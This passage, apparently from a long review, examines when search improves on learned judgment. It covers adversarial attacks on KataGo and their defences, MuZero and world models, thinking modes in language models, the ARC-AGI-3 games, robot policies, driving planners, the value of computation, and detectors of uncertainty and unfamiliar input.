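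An attacker that keeps training can thus learn to set up the capture where the search does not reach it. When an unfamiliar position arises by chance, no opponent has arranged it to defeat the search, so search may correct a larger share of the errors there than these win rates suggest.

### Training KataGo against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games when the new network played without search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same attack. Its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97.3% to 56%, so the retrained attacker was partly specific to the new network.

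Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions, which now covered more examples. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go network trained from scratch as a transformer. They chose a transformer because KataGo and most other Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups.

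The table shows how often newly trained ring attacks beat each defended network, including the May 2023 result.

| Defended network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | not reported | 78% |

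The rows don't show which defence is best, because the attackers trained for different lengths of time. But all the defences failed against a new attacker, and more search reduced the damage wherever the researchers tested two levels of search.

During the nine rounds, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each attacker it trained against, but not against the next one. People find these attacks only subtly different and about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned the particular shapes it met instead of a general way to judge rings. The training also somewhat weakened its ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final network lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

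The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a more likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spots may never expose them. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. The transformer was also a weaker player, reaching the level of top humans only at about 32,768 visits, and its attacker used several times as much computation.

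The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and gets nothing in return, and the rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but was much less effective with more search. Another attack, on the nine-round network, won 81% at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. Moderate search can therefore fix some errors even when an opponent has trained to exploit them.

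These results cover networks up to May 2024. KataGo has since adopted other network designs, including the one used in the 2026 comparison of policy and search. Testing whether these designs are safer would require a new attack.

### What people notice

According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can stop the ring attacks almost every time. The small group inside the ring has few liberties and no way to defend itself, so the player can capture it before the attacker captures the ring. The player can avoid the gift attack by keeping the two stones. Wang and colleagues analysed one game in detail, and their expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found a move to save the ring.

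A person can presumably apply the rules to this new case by counting a ring's liberties like those of any other group, so the unusual shape makes little difference. KataGo's search uses the same rules, but it has to play out the capture move by move to apply them, and its value function repeatedly steers the search toward other moves.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair to KataGo. The attacker trained on about a million games against a version of KataGo that never changed. Nobody can train that way against a person, and people may have blind spots that such training would expose. KataGo's weaknesses were also hard to find by ordinary play. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weaknesses before their work.

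### Search in unfamiliar mazes

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search helps when no attacker is looking for the worst case. Their tests of MuZero, described earlier, also separated two ways search helps during training. Using search only to set the network's training targets raised the median score from 46.7% to 68.5%, and using it only to choose the actions that produced the training data raised the score to 66.7%. Doing both raised it to 90.3%, a gain roughly equal to the two separate gains combined.

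When the trained agents used 625 simulations per action, far more than in training, their scores were typically 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number. These tests did not include Go, where other work has found that more search helps.

The team then tested agents on new mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, and some of the test mazes were of a different kind from those in training. The agents searched with the model they had learned in one condition and with the game's exact simulator in the other.

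With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance dropped sharply. With the simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, and performance didn't start to fall until 3,125 simulations. Even with the simulator, though, scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes. The simulator's exact rules couldn't make up for a policy and a value function that had learned too little.

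A further test shows how the value function can make a search perform badly. It replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action before looking deeper and does not use the policy. Performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, where five simulations are enough to try every action once, the agent did much worse than with its policy alone. The value function is probably least accurate after actions that the policy rarely takes, because training seldom covers them. A search that tries everything will pick a bad action if the value function rates it too highly, which is the same mechanism as in lookahead pathology.

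MCTS is less affected because the policy keeps it close to familiar actions. But in a novel situation, the right action may be one that the policy rarely takes. The search is then slow to try that action, and the value estimate may be wrong when it does.

Search can sometimes make up for a policy and value function that both fail. In the passing attack, KataGo's policy and value function failed completely, yet a few dozen visits of search were enough to counter it because the end of the game was so close. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search can't generalise well if the policy and value function don't, and that if they do, it is unclear whether a model is needed at all. This fits their maze results, but the KataGo example suggests it is too strong as a general rule.

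### When the model is learned too

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, but MuZero relies on a learned model, which can itself be wrong. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the model predicts only what planning uses (rewards, values and the policy), not what the next situation will look like, and its internal rules don't have to match the real ones.

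In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far these internal rules can be trusted. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They had each model predict the total reward from a series of actions and compared the prediction with the actual reward. The predictions became less accurate as the actions differed more from those the agent had taken in training.

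A much better policy would take actions that the learned model predicts badly, which limits how much planning can improve on a policy. Planning still gave substantially better results than the policy alone throughout training, though some of the gain may have come from the value function. He and colleagues found that the policy also helps by steering the search towards actions that the model predicts more accurately. The errors of a learned model are thus a second reason to keep a search close to familiar actions, in addition to the one that applies when the search uses exact rules.

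### New levels and new tasks

Planning with a learned model can still cope with some kinds of novelty. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) compared MuZero with a closely matched agent without a model or planning. They trained each agent on 500 levels per game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. MuZero did better on levels neither had seen. It improved further when it learned to predict aspects of its future observations, which gives the model more to learn from than rewards alone.

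The same methods helped less on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, when the agents had trained on 45 tasks and then faced new ones. The arm moves as before in a new task, but the goal is different, so what the agent has learned about the value of a situation may no longer apply. In a new Procgen level, by contrast, walls still block the way and coins are still worth collecting.

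Anand and colleagues use "planning" to mean both searching before acting and using a model in training, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from searching before acting. They also point out that very shallow planning, perhaps only one step, may be enough in these games.

A model may generalise better if it leaves out irrelevant details. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that searches with a learned model but limits the model to a few objects at each step. The agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The test grids ran in a different direction from the training grids and varied in difficulty, so no test view had occurred in training. The agent generalised better with this limit than without it. Lava and movement worked the same way in every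 grid, much as walls did in the mazes of Young and colleagues, so a model that had learned these local rules could apply them to a new layout.

Some planning agents generate a target state to aim for instead of simulating one action after another, which adds another way to fail. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most such agents pursue the states they generate, even impossible ones, and act erratically as a result. Zhao added a second learned component that estimates whether a target can be reached and rejects targets it classifies as unreachable, which significantly improved several kinds of planning agent. A program with exact rules can check reachability by searching for a legal path to the target, at least over short distances. The learned check depends on its training data, so it may also fail in situations unlike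 any it has seen.

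## Do language models, robots and driving systems show the same pattern?

In chess and Go, researchers can switch off search and leave everything else unchanged. Language models, robots and driving systems also act on learned judgment, but they seldom have exact rules to search with. Comparisons in these fields often change the model, the training data and the goal at once.

### Immediate answers and written reasoning

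A language model produces one *token*, a word or part of a word, per forward pass. A model that must answer immediately resembles a search-free policy, because it gets only one pass before its answer begins. Writing out its reasoning first gives it more passes and lets it propose an answer, find a fault in it and try another.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason in writing with comparable models without that training, across seven model families. The reasoning models corrected themselves in about 21 to 55% of their responses, compared with 3 to 15% for the others, and tested hypotheses in 22 to 52%, compared with 4 to 18%. On two text benchmarks, though, both kinds wrote out plans about equally often, so the training seems mainly to make models try and reject options more often.

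It may also change how models answer when they can't reason in writing. Hagendorff (2025), who designed a benchmark for the reasoning a model can do between two tokens, argues that this training teaches models to avoid large internal leaps and spread small steps over many tokens. If so, testing such a model with its reasoning switched off may understate how well a model trained for immediate answers could do.

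The comparison with search is limited because, in most tasks, a language model has no exact model of consequences to check its reasoning against. A chess program's search generates correct future positions even when it evaluates them poorly. A language model uses the same learned policy to write a step, an objection to that step and a verdict on the objection, so the misjudgment behind a wrong answer can also spoil the reasoning meant to catch it. The atomic chess experiment also showed that a model can correctly work out that a move fails and still play it.

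### The same model with and without thinking

Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can switch off, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the network. But a model may still write a lot with the mode off. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) tested small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On school mathematics problems, the weakest of them wrote an average of 261 tokens without the thinking stage and 2,455 with it. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it wrote 6,614 without and 15,214 with. The test therefore compared less written reasoning with more.

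*Failing to Falsify* (2026) comes closer to testing immediate answers. Qwen3 models had to discover a hidden rule over several turns. They wrote only about seven or eight tokens per turn without thinking, compared with more than 1,000 with thinking.

| Model | Task | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.7% | 85.7% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 68.6% | 83.8% |
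| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | Competition problems (AIME25) | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Discovering a hidden rule | 6.2% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Discovering a hidden rule | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Discovering a hidden rule | 32.5% | 41.3% |

Both comparisons isolate the effect of written reasoning because the network stays the same. The scores for hidden rules are consistent with 80 runs per model. If that is the number, the gain for Qwen3-32B is about seven runs and could be due to chance, but all three models improved.

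Without thinking, most of the two larger Qwen3 models' successes came from their first guess. With thinking, about two thirds came after a wrong first guess, and successful runs took 7 to 11 turns instead of 3 to 5. Reasoning helped the models recover from a mistaken first idea, as search does for a chess policy.

The gains are not clearly larger for hidden rules than for familiar kinds of mathematics, but the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. On familiar benchmarks, a model may also remember the answers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models sometimes solve school mathematics problems with no written reasoning. They may have worked out the answers internally or seen them in training. To distinguish the two, the study makes small edits to the problems that change the correct answer, because a model that relies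 on memory will tend to repeat the old one.

Editing a problem doesn't always make it novel in a useful way. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) points out that many altered benchmarks change only names and numbers, so the usual method still works. It therefore includes a set of problems altered to require harder methods than the originals. Similarly, in the Einstellung experiments, a small change to the board ruled out the familiar checkmate.

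*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested this kind of change by asking for sums in an unusual number base. In base 7, for example, 6 + 3 is 12, because nine is one seven and two ones. Distilled DeepSeek-R1 models usually worked straight through such problems without checking. When the researchers started the response with a word such as "Okay", which tends to trigger a more hesitant style with backtracking, performance improved by up to 60%. The same style made answers to simple factual questions worse.

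This suggests that rechecking helps most where the habitual answer is wrong, and that the models don't reliably detect when they need it. GPT-5's chess results, described earlier, fit the same idea, since reasoning improved its moves most on random boards, measured in pawns. However, the rechecking experiment compares two styles of written reasoning, not reasoning with an immediate answer.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports larger differences on 149 altered versions of well-known puzzles. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 59.7%, while GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3%. These gaps also reflect differences in training and size between the models in each pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25 puzzles that Claude Sonnet 4 failed, so the newer model probably does more than add reasoning to the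 same judgment.

Reasoning can also make little or no difference, or make results worse. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tasks about the letters in words, Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with thinking, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes. The study's explanation is that reasoning on an already easy task mostly adds variation to the format of the answer. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B was right on 96.1% of examples without thinking and 97.6% with it, by the strictest measure. Reasoning has little to correct when a policy already makes few mistakes, as with the stronger chess networks.

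### Search by a program and search in writing

In board games, researchers can give a language model real search. The transformer that Schultz and colleagues trained to finish chess games from winning positions also plays Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. It has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini models, but it learned only from game data and can't hold a conversation.

For *external search*, a separate program runs MCTS and uses the network to evaluate positions. In chess, the network also replaces the rules by writing out the board after each move, listing the legal moves and recognising the end of the game. The ratings below can't be compared between columns, because zero in each game is the rating of a basic tree search that evaluates positions by playing random moves.

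| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 1561 | 499 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 1602 | not tested | not tested |

Every row uses the same network, so the comparison isolates the effect of planning well. The exceptions are the first Connect Four and Hex ratings, which use a cruder method to turn the network's output into move scores. In chess and Chess960, that method lowers ratings by 50 to 65 points, much less than search adds in Connect Four and Hex.

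Search with 2,000 simulations added 340 points in chess and 324 in Chess960, so it did not help more in Chess960. But the network had trained on Chess960, so the shuffled positions were not novel to it. Without search, it was 153 points behind Stockfish level 15 in chess and 158 behind in Chess960. The search-free transformer of Ruoss and colleagues was 150 points behind in chess and 228 behind in Chess960. Schultz and colleagues suggest that training on Chess960 may explain their network's advantage there. If so, broader training removed a weakness that others might have tried to fix with search.

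The network also applied the rules accurately to randomly generated positions unlike any in normal play, writing the board after a move correctly 99.6% of the time. If the errors are independent, it would track a line of ten moves correctly about 96% of the time. Unlike MuZero, this network had learned to write out every square of the next position.

For *internal search*, the network writes the search tree itself. Schultz and colleagues trained it further on written-out searches up to three moves deep, with two to five options at each step. In one position, the network first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out its top three options one move further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It produced a tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of a sample of 5,980 positions. Its playing strength rose as it wrote larger trees.

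The same network generates both the large and small trees, so comparing them isolates the effect of the amount of search. A comparison with the original network would also include the effect of the extra training. The team stopped these games once one side was about twelve pawns ahead, because the network sometimes made aimless moves in won positions.

Internal search needs no separate program, but it still depends on training data that show how to search this particular kind of tree. A model playing a game with unknown rules has to work out what to search.

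### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests designed to measure how well people and AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Chollet (2026), who introduced the test, reported that people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

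By November the best systems had solved nearly all of it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Some models that do well on the grid puzzles still fail at the games. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that can infer a rule from examples can't necessarily discover one by experiment.

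ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six levels of reasoning. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the software condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
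| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning generally helped in the standard setup, though the model scored twice as high with none as with a little, which ARC Prize does not explain. Better memory helped far more. With no extra reasoning, the second setup raised the score by 61.5 points, while going from no extra reasoning to the maximum in the standard setup raised it by 27.5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it kept its reasoning between turns.

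Even at "none", Astra can write notes between turns, and those notes can contain plans. It can also learn from the results of its actions, which a chess policy does not do during a game. The 96.7% therefore does not show that Astra can play unfamiliar games on immediate judgment alone. The table isolates the effects of extra reasoning and memory, but not the effect of planning.

Astra wrote notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order, using a shorthand it made up for each game. When its earlier reasoning was kept and its effort was set to maximum, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it can't have relied mainly on trying things out in the game.

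In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, added others to handle combat and patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Astra was searching explicitly, using a model of the rules that it had built from a few observations. It can correct that model when a prediction fails, whereas the model in a trained network such as MuZero is fixed once training ends.

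Earlier models often failed at this stage. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood how the game worked as a whole. They sometimes dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one. More planning would not have helped much, because every plan would have used the wrong rules.

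Checking against examples can make up for much weak judgment. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and run on limited hardware without internet access. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model wrote programs to make the required change and tested them. For the games, the copies took a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis, then recorded which rules they had confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these results to many design and training choices, so they don't show how much the testing alone contributed.

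Such systems have improved quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the private ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.0% to 91.3% in a year.

High scores may partly reflect familiarity with the format. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warned that AI systems' reasoning still depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this could contaminate benchmarks in new ways. ARC Prize also notes that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear goals, and that the same action always has the same effect. These conditions suit building a model and searching it, but few of them hold for a robot in a kitchen.

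### Robots that repeat the usual movement

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The test tasks differ from the training tasks only slightly, in where the objects start.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. They tested three models, OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5, which all succeed more than 90% of the time on the original tasks. When the researchers moved the objects or altered the tasks slightly, success fell to nearly zero. The best result they single out was 38%, for pi0.5 on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two models scored zero.

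The failures look like the pull towards the usual answer. One instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the team replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made nearly the same movement as before.

A model may appear to cope with a reworded instruction only because the wording has little effect on its actions. A fair test needs some cases where the correct action stays the same and others where it changes. It should also compare each model with its own score under normal conditions, as the newer robot benchmark *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) does.

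Zhou and colleagues didn't add planning to any of the models, so their experiment shows how badly a learned policy can fail but not whether looking ahead would fix the failure. That probably depends on the kind of failure. In one test, a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn on the stove, but failed when instructed to do both in sequence. A planner that split the instruction into those two tasks might fix this. But if a model can't locate an object that has been moved, a planner that relies on the same perception would also have the object's position wrong.

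Training also did little to make the models learn anything more general. If an object is always in nearly the same place during training, going there works as well as looking for it. Training with objects in many places would remove this shortcut and might help more than planning.

### Simulating a few seconds of driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared learned driving planners with hand-written rules in 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The scenarios ran in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving.

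The simplest rule-based planner, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), follows the middle of a lane and sets its acceleration by the formula

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle in front and s* the safe distance. The constant a limits acceleration, and δ controls how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes when it gets too close to the vehicle in front.

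The team then added lookahead. Their planner, PDM-Closed, uses IDM to generate 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates four seconds of each path, assuming all other road users keep their current speed and direction, and scores it for safety, progress and comfort. It then follows the best one, or brakes hard if even that would lead to a collision within two seconds.

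| Planner | Type | Driving score | Match with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 86 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules with simulation | 92 | 42 |

The driving score measures how well the planner drives when it controls the car, and the last column measures how well it predicts the human driver's path. The learned planners predicted that path better but drove worse. PDM-Open, for example, sometimes drifted off the road within seconds as its small errors built up, which is the danger described earlier of copying an expert.

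The gap between learned and rule-based planners doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the two also differ in design, in the road information they use and, above all, in their objective. The learned planners were trained to predict a human driver's path rather than to drive safely.

Comparing IDM with PDM-Closed is a better test because both use the same driving rule. Adding simulation raised the score from 77 to 92. Without the forecast of other road users, the score fell to 86, so the forecast accounts for at least part of the gain. However, PDM-Closed chooses paths with a scoring formula much like the benchmark's, an advantage that a real driver would not have. Both planners also rely on hand-written rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much simulation would add to a learned policy.

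A third planner added a learned correction to PDM-Closed's path. When the correction applied to the whole path, the driving score fell from 92 to 58. When it applied only to the part more than two seconds ahead, the score stayed at 92, because the simulator's steering used only the first two seconds. This limited correction still made the planned path match human driving more closely.

These results are from 2023, so the ranking of learned and rule-based planners may no longer hold. The simulator also gave every planner perfect information about nearby vehicles, and PDM-Closed could not change lanes. Dauner and colleagues did not test unfamiliar towns or new kinds of scenario. PDM-Closed might have trouble there too, because its forecast is least reliable when another driver does something unexpected.

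## How can a system tell when its learned judgment needs checking?

Simulating a few seconds of traffic or searching a few hundred positions takes time, so a system that can't check every decision must choose which ones to check. Its own uncertainty is an imperfect guide, because some uncertain choices hardly matter and learned judgment can be wrong while appearing certain.

### When is more thought worth its cost?

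In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the *value of computation*. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises it as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation. When no further computation has a positive value, the system should stop and act.

Suppose a chess player gives move A a 60% chance of winning and move B a 57% chance. Ten seconds of calculation has a 20% chance of reversing the order, and when it does, B turns out to be better by 10 percentage points on average. If each second costs 0.1 points of winning chance, then

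net value = 0.20 × 10 − 10 × 0.1 = 1 point

so the player should calculate. If the chance of a reversal were only 2%, the gain would be 0.2 points and the player should simply play A. The same is true if the two moves are so close that a reversal is as likely as not but would gain only 1 point, because half a point doesn't cover the cost. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that choosing computations by how much information they provide can be arbitrarily bad for this reason. A computation can settle a question on which almost nothing depends.

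Tuisov also distinguishes the value of one more computation from the value of starting a longer series. One extra simulation in a large tree search will almost never change the most visited move, though 10,000 more might. A program that estimates only the value of the next simulation may therefore stop too early.

The main difficulty for learned judgment is accurately estimating the 20% chance of a reversal. If the network's own estimate is 2%, the program will skip a calculation that was worth making.

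### Where chess players spend their time

People seem fairly good at telling when their judgment needs checking in ordinary chess. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied 519 million moves from 12.49 million games on Lichess. For each position, they had Stockfish choose a move with the shallowest possible search, then used a much deeper search to find the best move and evaluate both. The benefit of computation is the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves, which is zero when both searches choose the same move. In one position with a large benefit, the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen, but the deeper search finds that this allows a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate.

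Players thought longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points, the average time per move increased by 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. Someone who spreads ten minutes over 40 moves has 15 seconds for each, so 6.7 seconds is a large increase.

The relationship was stronger among higher-rated players at every time limit, although Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. The difference remained when they replaced the shallow search with a model trained to imitate weaker players, so it doesn't depend on strong players' first ideas being more like Stockfish's.

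Players can't know the benefit of a calculation before making it, so the team also estimated an expected benefit by treating the values of five candidate moves as uncertain and averaging over what a calculation might reveal. This estimate predicted thinking times better. Players took longer when the expected benefit was high, even if the deeper search didn't change the move. However, the team used the deeper search to set the amount of uncertainty, so the estimate still contains information that players lacked.

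Russek and colleagues do not explain how players recognise the positions that deserve more time. The positions they studied also came from ordinary games, where players have had plenty of practice at noticing danger. In the Einstellung experiments, by contrast, many masters stopped looking after a few seconds even though a better move existed.

### Habit and planning in the brain

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain makes a similar choice. In their model, a habit system stores a value for each action, much as a trained network does. A planning system calculates an action's value by following its likely consequences, as a tree search does. Each system tracks how uncertain its estimate is, and the less uncertain one controls the action.

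Experimenters can tell planning from habit by changing what a reward is worth. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and collect food from a tray. The experimenters then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness, and let the rat press the lever again without delivering any food. A rat that plans should press less because it foresees food it no longer wants, while a rat acting from habit should keep pressing because the stored value of the lever hasn't changed.

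When a food loses its value, moderately trained rats press the lever for it less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing unless they have learned two actions that lead to two different foods. Going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food, stays sensitive to the change even after long training, though the evidence for this is weaker. Damage to a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum prevents pressing from becoming a habit. Even moderately trained rats become insensitive to the change if part of their prefrontal cortex is damaged.

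The model reproduces this pattern. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates are less uncertain early in training, but each step of lookahead adds some error. Stored values take longer to learn but can then be looked up without further computation. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so planning keeps its advantage. For the same reason, planning should normally take over in a new situation.

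However, the heavily trained rat also shows how this arrangement can fail. When the food becomes unappealing, the stored value is wrong, but in the model the habit system's uncertainty about that value stays as low as before. The habit system therefore keeps control when planning would be better.

The evidence in people is less clear. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reports that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex shifted people from planning towards habit-like choices. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to create habits in people through extra training. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) adds that planned actions can look like habits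 if an experiment doesn't reduce the reward's value enough.

### Networks that disagree

Engineers often estimate a network's uncertainty by training several copies from different random starting points and measuring how much their answers differ. The copies should agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three networks to predict what would happen next, then changed the conditions partway through a run. The table shows how each quantity changed relative to an identical run without the change. "Surprise" is the difference between the prediction and the image that arrived one step later.

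| Change | Error in the block's position | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| High friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the moment it happens | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the networks made much larger errors but agreed more closely with each other. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the block, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

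Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the networks using the block's position but not its response to the last push, which would reveal a slippery floor. All three networks share this blind spot, so adding more copies would probably not help. Surprise did rise, but only after the robot had acted, so it can help prevent a second mistake but not the first. The study covers one simulated task, and its networks had much less training than the original model, although the researchers confirmed the blind spot in that model too.

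Disagreement can still be useful in familiar conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and later error when the actions came from a policy performing the task, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such failures. When training forces all the copies to the same answer, their disagreement disappears even if they still lack the relevant knowledge. Otherwise, their disagreement comes from their random starting values, and its size depends on how the engineers set up the training.

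### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another approach is to check whether the input resembles the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors instead measure either whether the input produces unusual features inside the network or whether the network's choice of label is uncertain. A network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When Li and colleagues tested such a network on dogs, a detector based on its features scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They found that larger models, more data and ensembles did not solve the problem.

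Novelty is also an imperfect sign of error. The chess network trained without extra queens solved puzzles with extra queens almost as well as familiar ones, so flagging them for checking would usually have been unnecessary. Leela's forgotten puzzles came from ordinary games, so a novelty detector would have been unlikely to flag them.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reduces false alarms by combining two signals. Its system raises an alarm only if the robot's camera images stay unfamiliar for a while and the policy keeps proposing inconsistent movements. Across five simulated and real environments, it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. But because it requires both signals, it misses a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one whose proposed movements all close the gripper where the bottle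 used to be.

An alarm also needs a threshold, which engineers usually set using runs under familiar conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with extra objects, clutter and reworded instructions to a failure detector's training and calibration data. On a real robot running the pi0 policy, this raised the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. However, an alarm that always went off would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With a different policy, the detector with the added data scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for a constant alarm.

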